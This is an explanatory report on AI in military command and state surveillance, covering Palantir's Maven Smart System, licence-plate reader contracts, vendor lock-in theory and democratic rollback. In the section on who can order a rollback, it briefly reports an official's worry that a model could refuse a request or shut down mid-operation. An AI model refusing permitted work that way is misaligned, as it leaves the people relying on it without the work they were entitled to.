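# AI in Military Command and State Surveillance: Institutional Lock-in and Democratic Rollback

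## What would it mean to roll back an AI system in military command or surveillance?

Armed forces use AI to find targets in drone and satellite imagery, summarize intelligence and propose which aircraft should strike which targets. Police and security agencies use it to read license plates, search video and link files that used to sit in separate databases. Private companies build much of this software and rent it to governments. Rollback means undoing all or part of such an arrangement: replacing the supplier, restricting what officials may do with the system, giving up the task it performs, or dismantling the system and deleting its data. Rollback is hard when there is lock-in, meaning that a system is so difficult or expensive to leave that it stays in use even when the people in charge would no longer choose it.

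### The layers of a system

Different organizations often own different layers of a command or surveillance system. From the bottom up, the layers are computing and cloud storage, data feeds, a platform, AI models, workflows and trained staff.

A targeting officer looking for a mobile missile launcher relies on a system built in layers. The bottom layer is a set of servers on a classified network, where new software may run only after a security review. These servers receive data feeds such as drone video, satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US Central Command's system drew on 179 separate sources in 2024. The next layer is the platform, the software that connects feeds, models and users. For the US military, this is the Maven Smart System, which the data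 company Palantir owns and licenses to the government.

The platform also includes definitions that someone has to set, such as what the software counts as a "threat" and when it lists a unit as "ready". Kamien (2026) argued in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* that contractors now own these definitions and can change them without notice. Kamien runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming tools, and discloses this interest in the article.

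The platform runs trained AI components called models. An image detector puts a yellow box around the launcher in the video. A language model can search reports about the launcher's unit and suggest courses of action. Until 2026, that model was Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude had no connection to weapons and worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software.

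The workflow is the fixed order of steps on the screen. The officer clicks the yellow box to record the launcher as a formal detection. The software ranks the available aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said commanders used to need eight or nine systems for this. The top layer of the stack is the officer and everyone else who has learned which of the model's answers need checking.

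A police search has the same parts. Suppose a detective has half a license plate from a hit-and-run, types it into a search box, and gets back a list of cars, places and times. *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police*, a white paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (Stanley and Yu 2026), describes the systems behind that search. Flock Safety, the best-known US supplier of plate-reading cameras, stores its customers' images on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon holds the encryption keys. The feeds can include plate reads, body-camera video, emergency calls, jail bookings and records that police buy from commercial data brokers. Flock and its rival Axon both want to sell the platform that joins all of this data, which they describe as an "operating system" for a police department. Models read plate numbers from photographs, and some vendors offer software that flags "suspicious" patterns of movement.

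Police in the German state of Hesse can search more widely still, because their platform, hessenDATA, links previously unconnected databases. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) found the law behind the platform so broad that officers could build comprehensive profiles of people "with just one click".

One component can also be part of many systems. An article in Lawfare pointed out that Claude ran inside Palantir's platforms, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Bedrock, so an order to remove it reaches agencies that never signed a contract with Anthropic.

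### Lock-in, path dependence and popularity

Path dependence means that earlier choices make later ones easier or harder, or rule them out. Denver is a mild example. When the city dropped Flock, its license plate camera vendor, in early 2026, it turned to Axon, which already supplied its police with body cameras and stored the footage. The plate data will go to the same storage service, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver ends contract with license plate camera vendor Flock* (2026). Denver could have chosen another vendor, but its earlier purchases had made Axon the convenient choice.

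Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, and economists have modeled how it can grow from small early advantages. Vendor lock-in is dependence on one supplier whose software, data formats or licenses are costly to replace. The key measure is the switching cost, which covers everything a government spends or loses in switching, including new licenses, retraining, fresh security certification and work left undone in the meantime.

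*Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny et al., 2026) describes a civilian case in which the US Department of Agriculture paid $112 million more for Microsoft Office than for Google's equivalent, because switching would have cost more than that. The paper finds the same kind of lock-in in military AI, where a team may depend on one cloud company's tools, on data it prepared in one vendor's format, on a model that runs well only on certain hardware, or on its own staff's expertise in a single product.

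A system's continued use doesn't prove any of this, because it may be the best one available. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown researcher and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven keeps growing "because people like it", and they have reason to. In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS.

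Telling popularity from lock-in requires asking whether the people in charge would keep the system if leaving were easy. The agriculture department largely answered that question when it paid extra to stay. Outsiders can hardly ask it about Maven, since most of the commands that use the platform declined to discuss it with DefenseScoop. The answer can also change over time. Once the other 1,980 people have moved to new jobs, even an army that keeps the software because it works well can no longer easily go back.

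### Four kinds of rollback

Replacing a supplier changes who provides the software but not the task it performs. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose without limits set by the supplier. It labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and turned to other companies. Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September, including everything on Maven (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still doubted that the military had found an adequate replacement. The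 two accounts differ on how well the move went, but neither suggests that the military stopped using language models.

A rollback can keep the system and its supplier but restrict what officials may do with it. Germany's Constitutional Court did this in February 2023 to hessenDATA, the Hesse police's system for searching linked databases. Until Hesse passed a new law, police could use it to prevent crimes only if specific facts pointed to a particularly serious offense already committed and they expected similar offenses that would endanger life or the security of the state. They had to put their reasons in writing each time and leave out data from wiretaps, undercover officers and similar sources.

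Withdrawing a function means that the state stops performing it. In Mountain View, California, the police chief switched off the city's 30 plate readers on February 2, 2026, after an audit showed that federal and state agencies had accessed the data against city policy. Three weeks later, the council voted unanimously to end the contract and have the cameras taken down. This comes close to the fourth kind of rollback, dismantling a system and deleting its data, but the city's announcement, *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026), does not mention the images already collected. The program was also a pilot, which a city can give up far more easily than a tool that its detectives have built their work around.

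Denver's rollback combined a change of vendor with new limits on use, but the city kept reading license plates. It replaced Flock's 110 cameras with 50 from Axon, according to the ACLU of Colorado's *Denver City Council approves new Axon contract to replace Flock*. The new terms bar federal agencies from the data, forbid searches for civil immigration enforcement or abortion investigations, and cut storage from 30 days to 21. Flock's old images were to expire on the earlier 30-day schedule unless police needed them for an open case. Schneier (2026), in *Axon Is Another License Plate Surveillance Company*, doubted that such a switch makes any difference to privacy. That seems too harsh for Denver, which also changed the terms, though the new limits depend on the city's ability to check that Axon keeps them. The digital-rights group EFF noted that campaigners in Austin got the Flock contract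 stopped, but the city went on reading plates through Axon.

A government may find it easy to drop a particular AI model but close to impossible to do without one. A defense ministry with three approved language models can drop any one of them at short notice. But if its targeting cells have shrunk from 2,000 people to 20, it will struggle to have them work without any model.

### Who can order one

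The executive can move fastest. President Trump used a Truth Social post to tell every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months. A legislature can forbid a use, attach conditions or refuse funding, but it needs a majority each time, often in two chambers. According to Stanley and Yu, the US House passed a bill in 2024 to limit what police may buy from data brokers, but the Senate did not pass it.

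Courts can take away a system's legal basis. The German judges found two nearly identical provisions unconstitutional in the same ruling but treated them differently. They declared Hamburg's void, which police had never used. Hesse's police had used their power thousands of times a year, and the court let it stay in force, under the restrictions described above, until September 30, 2023 at the latest. One of its reasons was that lawmakers might consider the power important to police work in Hesse. Heavy use therefore seems to have helped keep the system running for a while, even though the court found its legal basis unconstitutional.

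Local councils approve and end contracts, and some American cities legally require police to get the council's permission before deploying surveillance technology. Suppliers can also withdraw, as Google did in 2018 when it left Project Maven, the program that produced the Maven Smart System, after its employees protested. Palantir took over the work. A cloud supplier can even disable equipment that a customer already has, for instance in a dispute over fees. On a podcast reported by Fortune (2026), Michael described a similar worry for the military, that a model could shut down or refuse a request in the middle of an operation with no alternative at hand.

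All five can roll something back, but only some of these acts count as democratic rollback. (Political scientists sometimes use that phrase for the decline of democracy itself.) The term should mean that elected representatives or courts can decide that the state will do less with a system or stop using it, and can enforce that decision against an agency that wants to keep it. The removal of Anthropic doesn't qualify, because the executive removed a supplier that insisted on limits in order to be free of them. The episode shows that the Pentagon can overrule a contractor, but leaves open whether anyone can make the Pentagon itself give up a system.

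Denver shows that a mayor can keep a surveillance program running without the city council's approval. In May 2025 the council voted 12–0 against a larger Flock contract, after the mayor's own administration withdrew its support. The mayor's office announced that it would extend the existing pilot anyway, as Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025) reported. The mayor extended the contract twice without the council. The decision returned to the council only with the Axon deal, which the council approved 7–6 on March 31, 2026.

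According to The Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026), Councilmember Sarah Parady objected that without a city ordinance, the contract left the police and the executive to decide on any expansion. Kevin Flynn, who voted for the contract, thought its safeguards were stronger than anything an ordinance would contain. The contract binds the company for a year, while an ordinance would also bind the next mayor. Stanley and Yu observe that voters can at least remove a mayor, but have no such power over a company with a long contract.

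### Three views of how reversible these systems are

Some writers think that dependence is becoming close to irreversible. Bria (2025), in *The Authoritarian Stack*, mapped a network of firms and investors that, in the project's account, is turning core state functions into private platforms. A text on the same theme from the German Missions in Canada warns that once Palantir becomes indispensable "the transformation is irreversible". A truly indispensable system would be hard to remove, but whether these systems have reached that point is an open question. Laruelle, in *When the State Becomes Software*, argues that some have, and cites a document in which the US immigration agency ICE justified a contract by Palantir's "deep institutional knowledge" of its operations.

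Others hold that governments can remove these systems whenever they have the political will. EFF points to cities that declined to renew their contracts, including Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, which together ended the use of 82 cameras. TechSpot reported that the Oakland group Secure Justice counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026. But this count covers canceled suppliers, and Austin and Denver show that a city can drop a supplier without giving up the function it provided.

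The third view is that lock-in is real but differs by layer. An article in War on the Rocks argues that every technical choice carries some lock-in, but that a switch taking two days is a different problem from one taking two decades. Claude's removal fits this view fairly well. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model was simple, while Kahn expected delays from security approval and from the habits of people who had built their work around it. Kamien would place the strongest lock-in at a lower layer, in the definitions, which stay with the vendor even when every interface is open. The Pentagon has not tested how hard that layer is to replace. Within weeks of ordering Claude's removal, it directed that Maven become a program of record, with its own budget line and a place in the five-year spending plan.

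## Why can an early choice of technology become hard to reverse?

Economists worked out much of the theory of lock-in during the 1980s by studying the history of typewriters, railways and car engines. W. Brian Arthur developed its standard model. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where cars arrive more or less all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose almost at random. Once one side gets ahead, it becomes the safer choice, and soon everyone drives on it. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, because something as small as a dog running into the road might have decided it. Once everyone drives on the same side, a small reward for switching would not persuade anyone to change.

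### Arthur's model of two technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) popularized a model in which two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A technology also improves as more people use it, so every buyer gains from earlier adoptions.

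Take a buyer who prefers B. Let p be what A would be worth to this buyer if nobody else had adopted it, and q what B would be worth, so that q is larger than p. Let g be the gain from each earlier adopter. If m buyers have already chosen A and n have chosen B, then A is worth p + g·m and B is worth q + g·n. The buyer takes A, despite preferring B, when

p + g·m > q + g·n, which is the same as m − n > (q − p) / g.

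The left side is A's lead, and the right side is the strength of the buyer's preference divided by the gain per adopter. Lock-in therefore happens later when preferences are strong and sooner when the gain per adopter is large.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that military units are choosing between two command platforms, A and B. Units that prefer B value A at 8 and B at 11, plus 0.5 for each unit that has already adopted the platform. A's lead must exceed (11 − 8) / 0.5 = 6 units to outweigh that preference, so these units choose A once it leads by seven. If 20 units have A and 13 have B, the next unit that prefers B gets 18 from A and 17.5 from B. It chooses A, which widens the lead, so all later units choose A too.

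Suppose also that the units that prefer A value it at 12 and B at 8. They would join B only if it led by nine. Until one platform reaches its winning lead, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each arrival. If the platforms start even, A has a 9/16 chance of winning, or 56%. If the first three units to arrive happen to prefer A, its chance rises to 12/16, or 75%.

A government's ability to change the result also depends on when it acts. When 20 units have adopted A and 13 have adopted B, a subsidy of slightly more than 0.5 would lead the next unit that prefers B to choose it. After another 100 adoptions of A, the same unit would need a subsidy of more than 50.5.

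The technology that becomes standard can be the worse one. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, reproduces an example of Arthur's in which the first buyer would get a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from technology B. That buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. But B's payoff grows faster as more people adopt it, so B would have been the better choice for a group of more than thirty.

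The US Navy may have produced a real case of lock-in when it adopted light-water nuclear reactors early for its submarines and developed them heavily. Cowan (1990) reports that light water was entrenched in the civilian power market by the time other reactor types were ready for it, and that light water is considered inferior to those alternatives.

In Arthur's simplified model, buyers cannot wait, they ignore what later buyers will do, and nobody owns A or B. But Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, and an owner can cut its price to win the early users who matter most. Lock-in also requires that adoption keep bringing new advantages. Arthur noted that if the gains from learning level off, two technologies may share a market. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, simulated an extended version of the model and found no lock-in unless the gains from adoption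 continued.

Arthur traced such gains to four sources: high set-up costs, learning through use, the benefit of using what others use, and the expectation that a technology will become the standard. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) later applied them to political institutions. All four plausibly apply to a command platform. Connecting it to a classified network is expensive, and staff get better at it with practice while their older skills fade. It becomes more useful when neighboring units have it too, and officers who expect it to become the standard have good reason to learn it now.

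### Switching costs and hold-up

Buyers in Arthur's model choose a technology once and keep it, but a defense ministry has to renew its licenses and faces switching costs each time. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces these costs to any investment tied to the current seller that the buyer would have to make again with a new one.

Sellers who know that buyers will find it hard to switch often charge little at first and more later, as with cheap printers and expensive ink. In the simplest models this does no harm, because firms compete for the whole stream of purchases and the early discount makes up for the later overcharge. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, think the result is usually worse. Sellers stop competing for one another's customers, and a newcomer that needs to win many of those customers to survive can hardly get started.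 Governments have a further problem, because the official who accepts the discount has often left before the expensive renewal.

Hold-up occurs at renewal, when one side uses the other's sunk investment to demand better terms. For example, two suppliers might each offer a platform for $20 million a year. A ministry picks one and spends $50 million on connections and training that work only with that platform. Five years later, the rival still charges $20 million a year, but switching to it would cost another $50 million. The current supplier can therefore charge almost $30 million a year over a five-year renewal and still be cheaper than switching.

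Before signing, the ministry had two competing bidders. Now one of them has an advantage that the other cannot match unless somebody makes a large payment. The economist Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation" in 1985. The supplier may use its advantage to raise the price, deliver late or refuse changes the ministry wants. The ministry cannot prevent this by fixing every future price and service in the contract, because nobody can list today what an army will need from its software in ten years. Terms on data and software rights can at least make it cheaper to switch suppliers.

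Some of these investments never appear in a budget. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared the information channels and codes that an organization needs to durable capital equipment. An army whose units all report in one platform's categories has made this kind of investment.

### An invented example: a replacement that pays back too late

Suppose a country elects its government every four years, and its army pays $100 million a year for its command platform. A rival platform would do the same job for $60 million a year, but switching would cost $200 million upfront for new connections, retraining, security approval and a period of running both systems.

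| Period | Keep the old platform | Replace it | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | $400 million | $440 million | costs $40 million more |
| 5 years | $500 million | $500 million | breaks even |
| 10 years | $1,000 million | $800 million | saves $200 million |

A minister who orders the replacement on the first day in office will have spent an extra $40 million by the next election, and a successor will collect the savings. The replacement is still a good investment, because it gains about $109 million over ten years even if the treasury discounts future savings at 5% a year.

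Now suppose the minister keeps the existing system, and the cost of switching grows by $30 million a year as the army adds data feeds and trains more people. The next minister would have to pay $320 million to switch. Replacement would still save a net $80 million over ten years, but it would show a net loss of $160 million by the election. The minister after that would have to pay $440 million, and replacement would lose a net $40 million even over ten years. Each minister made a sensible choice for a four-year term, but their combined delays made replacement too expensive to be worthwhile.

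The example assumes that ministers consider only what happens before the next election. Some look further ahead, and a budget office or an auditor can push ministers to do so. The example also leaves out the risk that the new platform fails during a crisis, which would probably make a minister even more cautious.

### Why politics makes reversal harder

Pierson, a political scientist then at Harvard, argued that path dependence is stronger in politics than in markets for several reasons, including politicians' short time horizons. He quoted a remark attributed to David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010, namely the long-term financing of Social Security.

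Pierson names four features that lead political arrangements to reinforce themselves.

- Political action is mostly collective. A legislator who wants to end a program needs a majority, and possible allies hold back until they expect others to join.
- Laws and public policies bind everyone, including people who dislike them. An unhappy customer can leave a shop, but a resident can't choose a different police database.
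- People in authority can use it to change the rules in their own favor, so a small advantage in power can grow.
- Results are hard to read. Politics has no equivalent of a price or a profit figure, and people tend to filter out evidence against what they already believe.

The market forces that correct mistakes are also weaker in government, where an agency rarely faces a rival that will take its customers if it performs badly. Even when officials learn that something has failed, the rules often favor keeping it. Politicians write some of those rules deliberately, so that their own policies will survive when their opponents take power.

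Pierson accepts that competition has some force in international relations. This should give command software a harder test than police databases ever face, since an army with a bad targeting platform may lose battles. But war doesn't test whether an army uses its software lawfully, so a system that wins battles while escaping legal control would still pass.

Governments can also order everyone to change at once, which markets cannot do. Pierson's example is Britain's shift to the metric system, which he considers a modest case because switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. Armies are especially good at coordinating such moves. In the invented platform race above, a defense minister could order every unit onto B. That would solve the coordination problem, but the ministry would still have to pay for the new connections and the retraining.

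### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a society can change a technology cheaply while it is new, but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so entrenched that controlling it is slow and expensive. He advised decision-makers to favor choices they could later correct at low cost, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

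Mountain View was lucky to discover the misuse of its license plate readers while they were still in a pilot program. But by the time the German court ruled on Hesse's police platform, officers had already come to rely on it.

The dilemma is less severe when officials can foresee the harm. Cities that buy license plate readers can by now expect other agencies to want the data. Officials can also pay for trials and outside audits to learn more before they commit. The dilemma is worst for effects that appear only after wide use, such as a change in how commanders make decisions.

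### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis agreed that early choices have lasting effects, but in a 1995 article they disputed the claim that markets often get stuck with a bad technology when a better one is within reach. They accused other writers of confusing three kinds of path dependence.

In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. Someone who once parted their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the choice because it turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time, so Liebowitz and Margolis do not call it inefficient. In third-degree path dependence, people knew, or could have known, of a better and feasible alternative but did not take it. Only this kind counts as a market failure, because only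 in this case could someone have chosen better at the time.

They expected third-degree errors to be rare. In Arthur's example, buyers who expect a large group, and know that B will be better for one, will choose B. If nobody knows that B will be better, the result is an unlucky choice of the second degree. A third-degree error requires somebody who knows that B is better but fails to profit from it. That person could buy the rights to B, subsidize its first users and earn the money back from later ones, much as a landowner can offer cheap leases to the first firms in a new business district. Arthur's model rules this out because nobody in it owns the technologies.

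The history of video recorders supports their argument, because an early lead did not protect the product that buyers liked less. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS had a larger cassette and could record for longer, which most buyers wanted, and it outsold Betamax within months of its American launch in 1977. By 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS. This history contradicts the usual story that Betamax was the better format and lost through luck.

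Their best-known target was the QWERTY keyboard. According to Arthur, Christopher Sholes arranged the keys in 1873 to stop his typewriter's type bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned on them and schools taught the layout. August Dvorak's 1932 keyboard was reportedly 35% faster, but it never caught on. Paul David's 1985 article repeated a claim that typists who switched to Dvorak would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

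In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis attacked the evidence that the Dvorak keyboard is much better than QWERTY. They traced much of the keyboard's reputation to a wartime US Navy study that Dvorak himself appears to have run. They also cited a 1956 government test in which retraining typists on Dvorak was not worth the cost. If Dvorak isn't much better, QWERTY's survival needs no special explanation.

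Klemperer replied that early users had more influence on the outcome than later ones, whether or not the Dvorak keyboard was better. Nothing could have persuaded the first typists in the 1800s to wait for a better layout, even though there was clearly a chance that someone would invent one. Klemperer also questioned whether ownership solves the problem. Owners have a reason to promote their technology, so the outcome tends to favor proprietary products over open ones that nobody is paid to promote.

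Pierson's reply matters most for armies and police forces, because the remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on, such as patents and investors willing to wait for a return, work through markets. Nobody can patent a better oversight law or earn a profit by repealing a surveillance power. Pierson also defended the study of second-degree cases, since unlucky choices still explain why institutions look as they do. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) themselves wrote that claims of inferior lock-in lack empirical support "in private markets", and that less is known about other settings.

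Their criticism considerably weakens the famous anecdotes, and anyone who calls a system a mistake merely because it is old and hard to leave now has to show that it is one. They are confident that somebody will fix a known mistake, but that confidence applies poorly to a ministry that has few suppliers and plans only four years ahead.

### A test for harmful lock-in

Lock-in alone does not show that a government has made a mistake. The definition of third-degree path dependence suggests testing for harmful lock-in by asking whether a better option was available, known and affordable.

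An option was available if it existed, even if it was an older method or doing without the system. It was known if people who could have acted on it had the information or could reasonably have obtained it. It was affordable if its benefits exceeded the full cost of switching, with both counted over the system's expected years of use rather than one term of office.

In the invented example, the first minister had an option that met all three conditions, so keeping the old platform was a harmful choice. The third minister had no such option, because switching had become too expensive, and was right to keep the platform. The first minister had made the mistake eight years earlier. The US Department of Agriculture may have been in the third minister's position when it paid extra to stay with Microsoft. If so, whichever earlier decision made leaving so expensive deserves the criticism.

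Collingridge's dilemma mostly produces second-degree cases, which pass the test because nobody knew about the harm when the choice was made. But officials often know that they can't predict a technology's harms. If they could have cheaply kept the ability to switch, with a shorter contract or data in a format that other software can read, a better option was available, known and affordable.

Applying the test to public systems means deciding what "better" means. Liebowitz and Margolis measure it by total wealth. But a police database can solve crimes at low cost and still be the worse option if it violates the constitution, and that judgment belongs to courts and legislatures.

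Secrecy also makes it hard to say what is "known." An agency may know how often its software flags the wrong person while the committee that controls its budget does not. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a similar situation in a hypothetical version of the video recorder story. Most buyers prefer Betamax but don't know that the others do too, and VHS wins. They count this as a third-degree error because the information existed and only had to reach the buyers.

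## How did the US military come to depend on one company's command platform?

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, US drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have AI screen the video first, detecting, labeling and tracking vehicles and people so that analysts could concentrate on what mattered. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that staff had spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it, according to CSIS.

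Google, the project's main industry partner, left after the employee protests of 2018, and Palantir soon took over its contract. Microsoft, Amazon and the image-recognition company Clarifai also worked on the project. Toh and Mullins point out that the public debate at the time was mostly about the dangers of automated warfare, and much less about whether the military should outsource this work at all. The project continued without Google, which suggests that changing suppliers was still fairly easy.

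The name Maven now refers to both the wider program, which includes the image-detection models, and Palantir's platform, the Maven Smart System. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to divide the work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, took the image models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licenses. *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022) reported that Congress was holding up the handover. NGA's part became a program of record in 2023, three years before the Pentagon ordered the same status for the platform.

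### From a $480 million contract to a $1.5 billion request

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. The contract expanded access from a limited number of operators trying out a prototype to thousands of users at the Joint Staff and at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A Palantir executive said the company would also connect other firms' AI tools and any new sensor the government bought, according to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*.

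The $480 million was a ceiling on orders. This type of contract requires the government to buy only a small minimum, so the Pentagon was legally free to stop ordering. Instead, in May 2025 it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 because officials expected demand to grow.

The platform had more than 20,000 users at that point and about 50,000 in January 2026. Then the United States went to war with Iran, and by September the number had passed 100,000. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the last two figures at a conference. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said there that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

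In a memo of March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the platform a program of record by the end of September. Someone has to find money for a pilot project each year, but planners put money for a program of record in the five-year plan, and anyone who wants to end the program has to take that money out. The status also prompts the armed services to write doctrine, organize training and plan maintenance for the system.

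DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reported on the budget line that pays for Maven licenses and related command software. The Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on it in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026. For 2027 it requested more than $2 billion, including over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. That one-year sum exceeds the ceiling the Pentagon had set for the entire contract through 2029. It plans to request at least $1.9 billion more in each of the following four years. The increase reflects a plan to give many more people access, so it does not show that Palantir has raised its prices.

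Feinberg signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir" on August 4, 2026. The memo describes work outside Maven that helps the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in making munitions. Feinberg told officials to find up to $243.9 million for Palantir's services through March 2027 and to look for ways to fund them through December 2028. Vincent (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* that Feinberg named neither the products nor the source of the money. A defense official called such memos standard practice and not exclusive to one vendor, but declined to name another company that had benefited in the same way.

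### Did Maven become a program of record on time?

The deadline was September 30, 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced meeting it. Feinberg's March memo set almost two dozen tasks, including moving oversight of the platform from NGA to the Chief Digital and AI Office and moving every Maven contract under an existing Army agreement. The memo also let the Pentagon's research and engineering office push back the dates if a task would disrupt the service.

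DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) quoted a Pentagon official in early August as saying the department was still "continuing to evaluate programmatic options" for command and control. Harper's article, published eight days before the deadline, repeated Feinberg's order without reporting that anyone had completed it. Part of the change had clearly happened by then, since the 2027 request attributes its increase to the move to program-of-record status. Congress still has to approve that money.

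Maven kept spreading regardless. On October 1, a new license opened it to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, on whatever networks their personnel may use. The previous license had covered only certain units and one secret-level network. Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that an updated plan for using the platform would follow separately.

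### Who owns it?

Toh and Mullins write that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, even though taxpayers paid for its development. But the Marine Corps' October message calls the system "government-owned, contractor-operated", and *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) also describes the government as the owner.

Both descriptions may be partly right, because the platform has several parts. The Marine Corps message also refers to data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. But the underlying software is Palantir's commercial product, and the government pays for licenses to use it, which it probably wouldn't do if it fully owned the software. Stanley has called Maven "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, he defended licensing at a cybersecurity conference: "Instead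 of owning the software, I'll pay a license for that". Under this arrangement, the supplier develops the software and the military gets improvements throughout the license period.

Rollback depends on what would happen if the license ended. For that purpose, the government would own Maven if it could keep the software running and hire another company to change it. The Pentagon does not seem to have published the contract terms that would show whether it could.

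Under US procurement rules, the government's rights to software usually depend on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all of it, it normally gets unlimited rights and can change the code or give it to anyone. If the government and the company shared the cost, the government can give the code to another contractor for government work but not for commercial sale, and its rights become unlimited later, usually after five years. If the company paid for everything, the government can run the software but generally cannot pass it to a competitor.

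These rules cover software written for the military. When the Pentagon buys commercial software, it generally accepts the license the company offers other customers, unless it negotiates better terms. The Marine Corps message describes Maven as a commercial platform.

If the Army pays a company $10 million to add a map of ammunition stocks to a commercial product, it may get full rights to the map's code. But if the map works only inside the company's product, those rights are of little use to a rival, who would have to rebuild everything underneath the map.

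The platform's definitions are even harder to transfer to another platform. Officials often rely on a law that requires major weapons programs to use modular designs and open interfaces. Kamien considers the law a real advance but argues that it covers only how systems connect and exchange data. Two platforms can exchange data perfectly while one classifies a unit as ready and the other does not.

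Kamien imagines a platform whose warning threshold suits one adversary in one region. When a different adversary starts moving its forces, an experienced analyst recognizes the preparations, but the platform gives no warning. Because its categories are proprietary, she cannot show her commander where the software goes wrong. The same secrecy would slow a change of supplier. A new supplier could receive all the military's data without the rules that turn it into warnings, and commanders would have to write and test those rules again. Congress has ordered common definitions across the Defense Department, but Kamien reports that the effort has not yet reached the command platforms.

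### Buying more without a competition

An enterprise agreement is a master contract that lets many offices place orders on agreed terms. In 2025 the Army signed one with Palantir, worth up to $10 billion over ten years, that combined many of its existing contracts. This is the agreement Feinberg moved the Maven contracts to. It saves paperwork and can bring volume discounts, but it also makes Palantir one of the easiest suppliers for an official to choose.

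Other parts of the military order through the Army's agreement. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists an order from the Defense Information Systems Agency for licenses to try out Palantir's platform in the agency's financial operations. The agency held no competition, saying that only one company could provide the product. The Navy gave the same reason for an order of Palantir licenses, also listed on HigherGov. Only Palantir can supply Palantir licenses, so to hold a competition, an agency would have to describe the job it needs done before it names a product.

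Federal rules allow such sole-source awards if the agency documents a good reason. Urgency, national security, essential follow-on work, and the lack of another capable supplier can all qualify. Each new Maven contract makes the last two easier to claim, because it puts more of the military's work on Palantir's software.

According to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, Palantir has received $3.2 billion in government contract commitments since 2024, about half of them without competition. Feinberg's August memo included none of the usual justifications for skipping competition. Across the federal government, contracts without competition rose to 14.8% of all awards in the first half of 2026, from 12.6% a year earlier.

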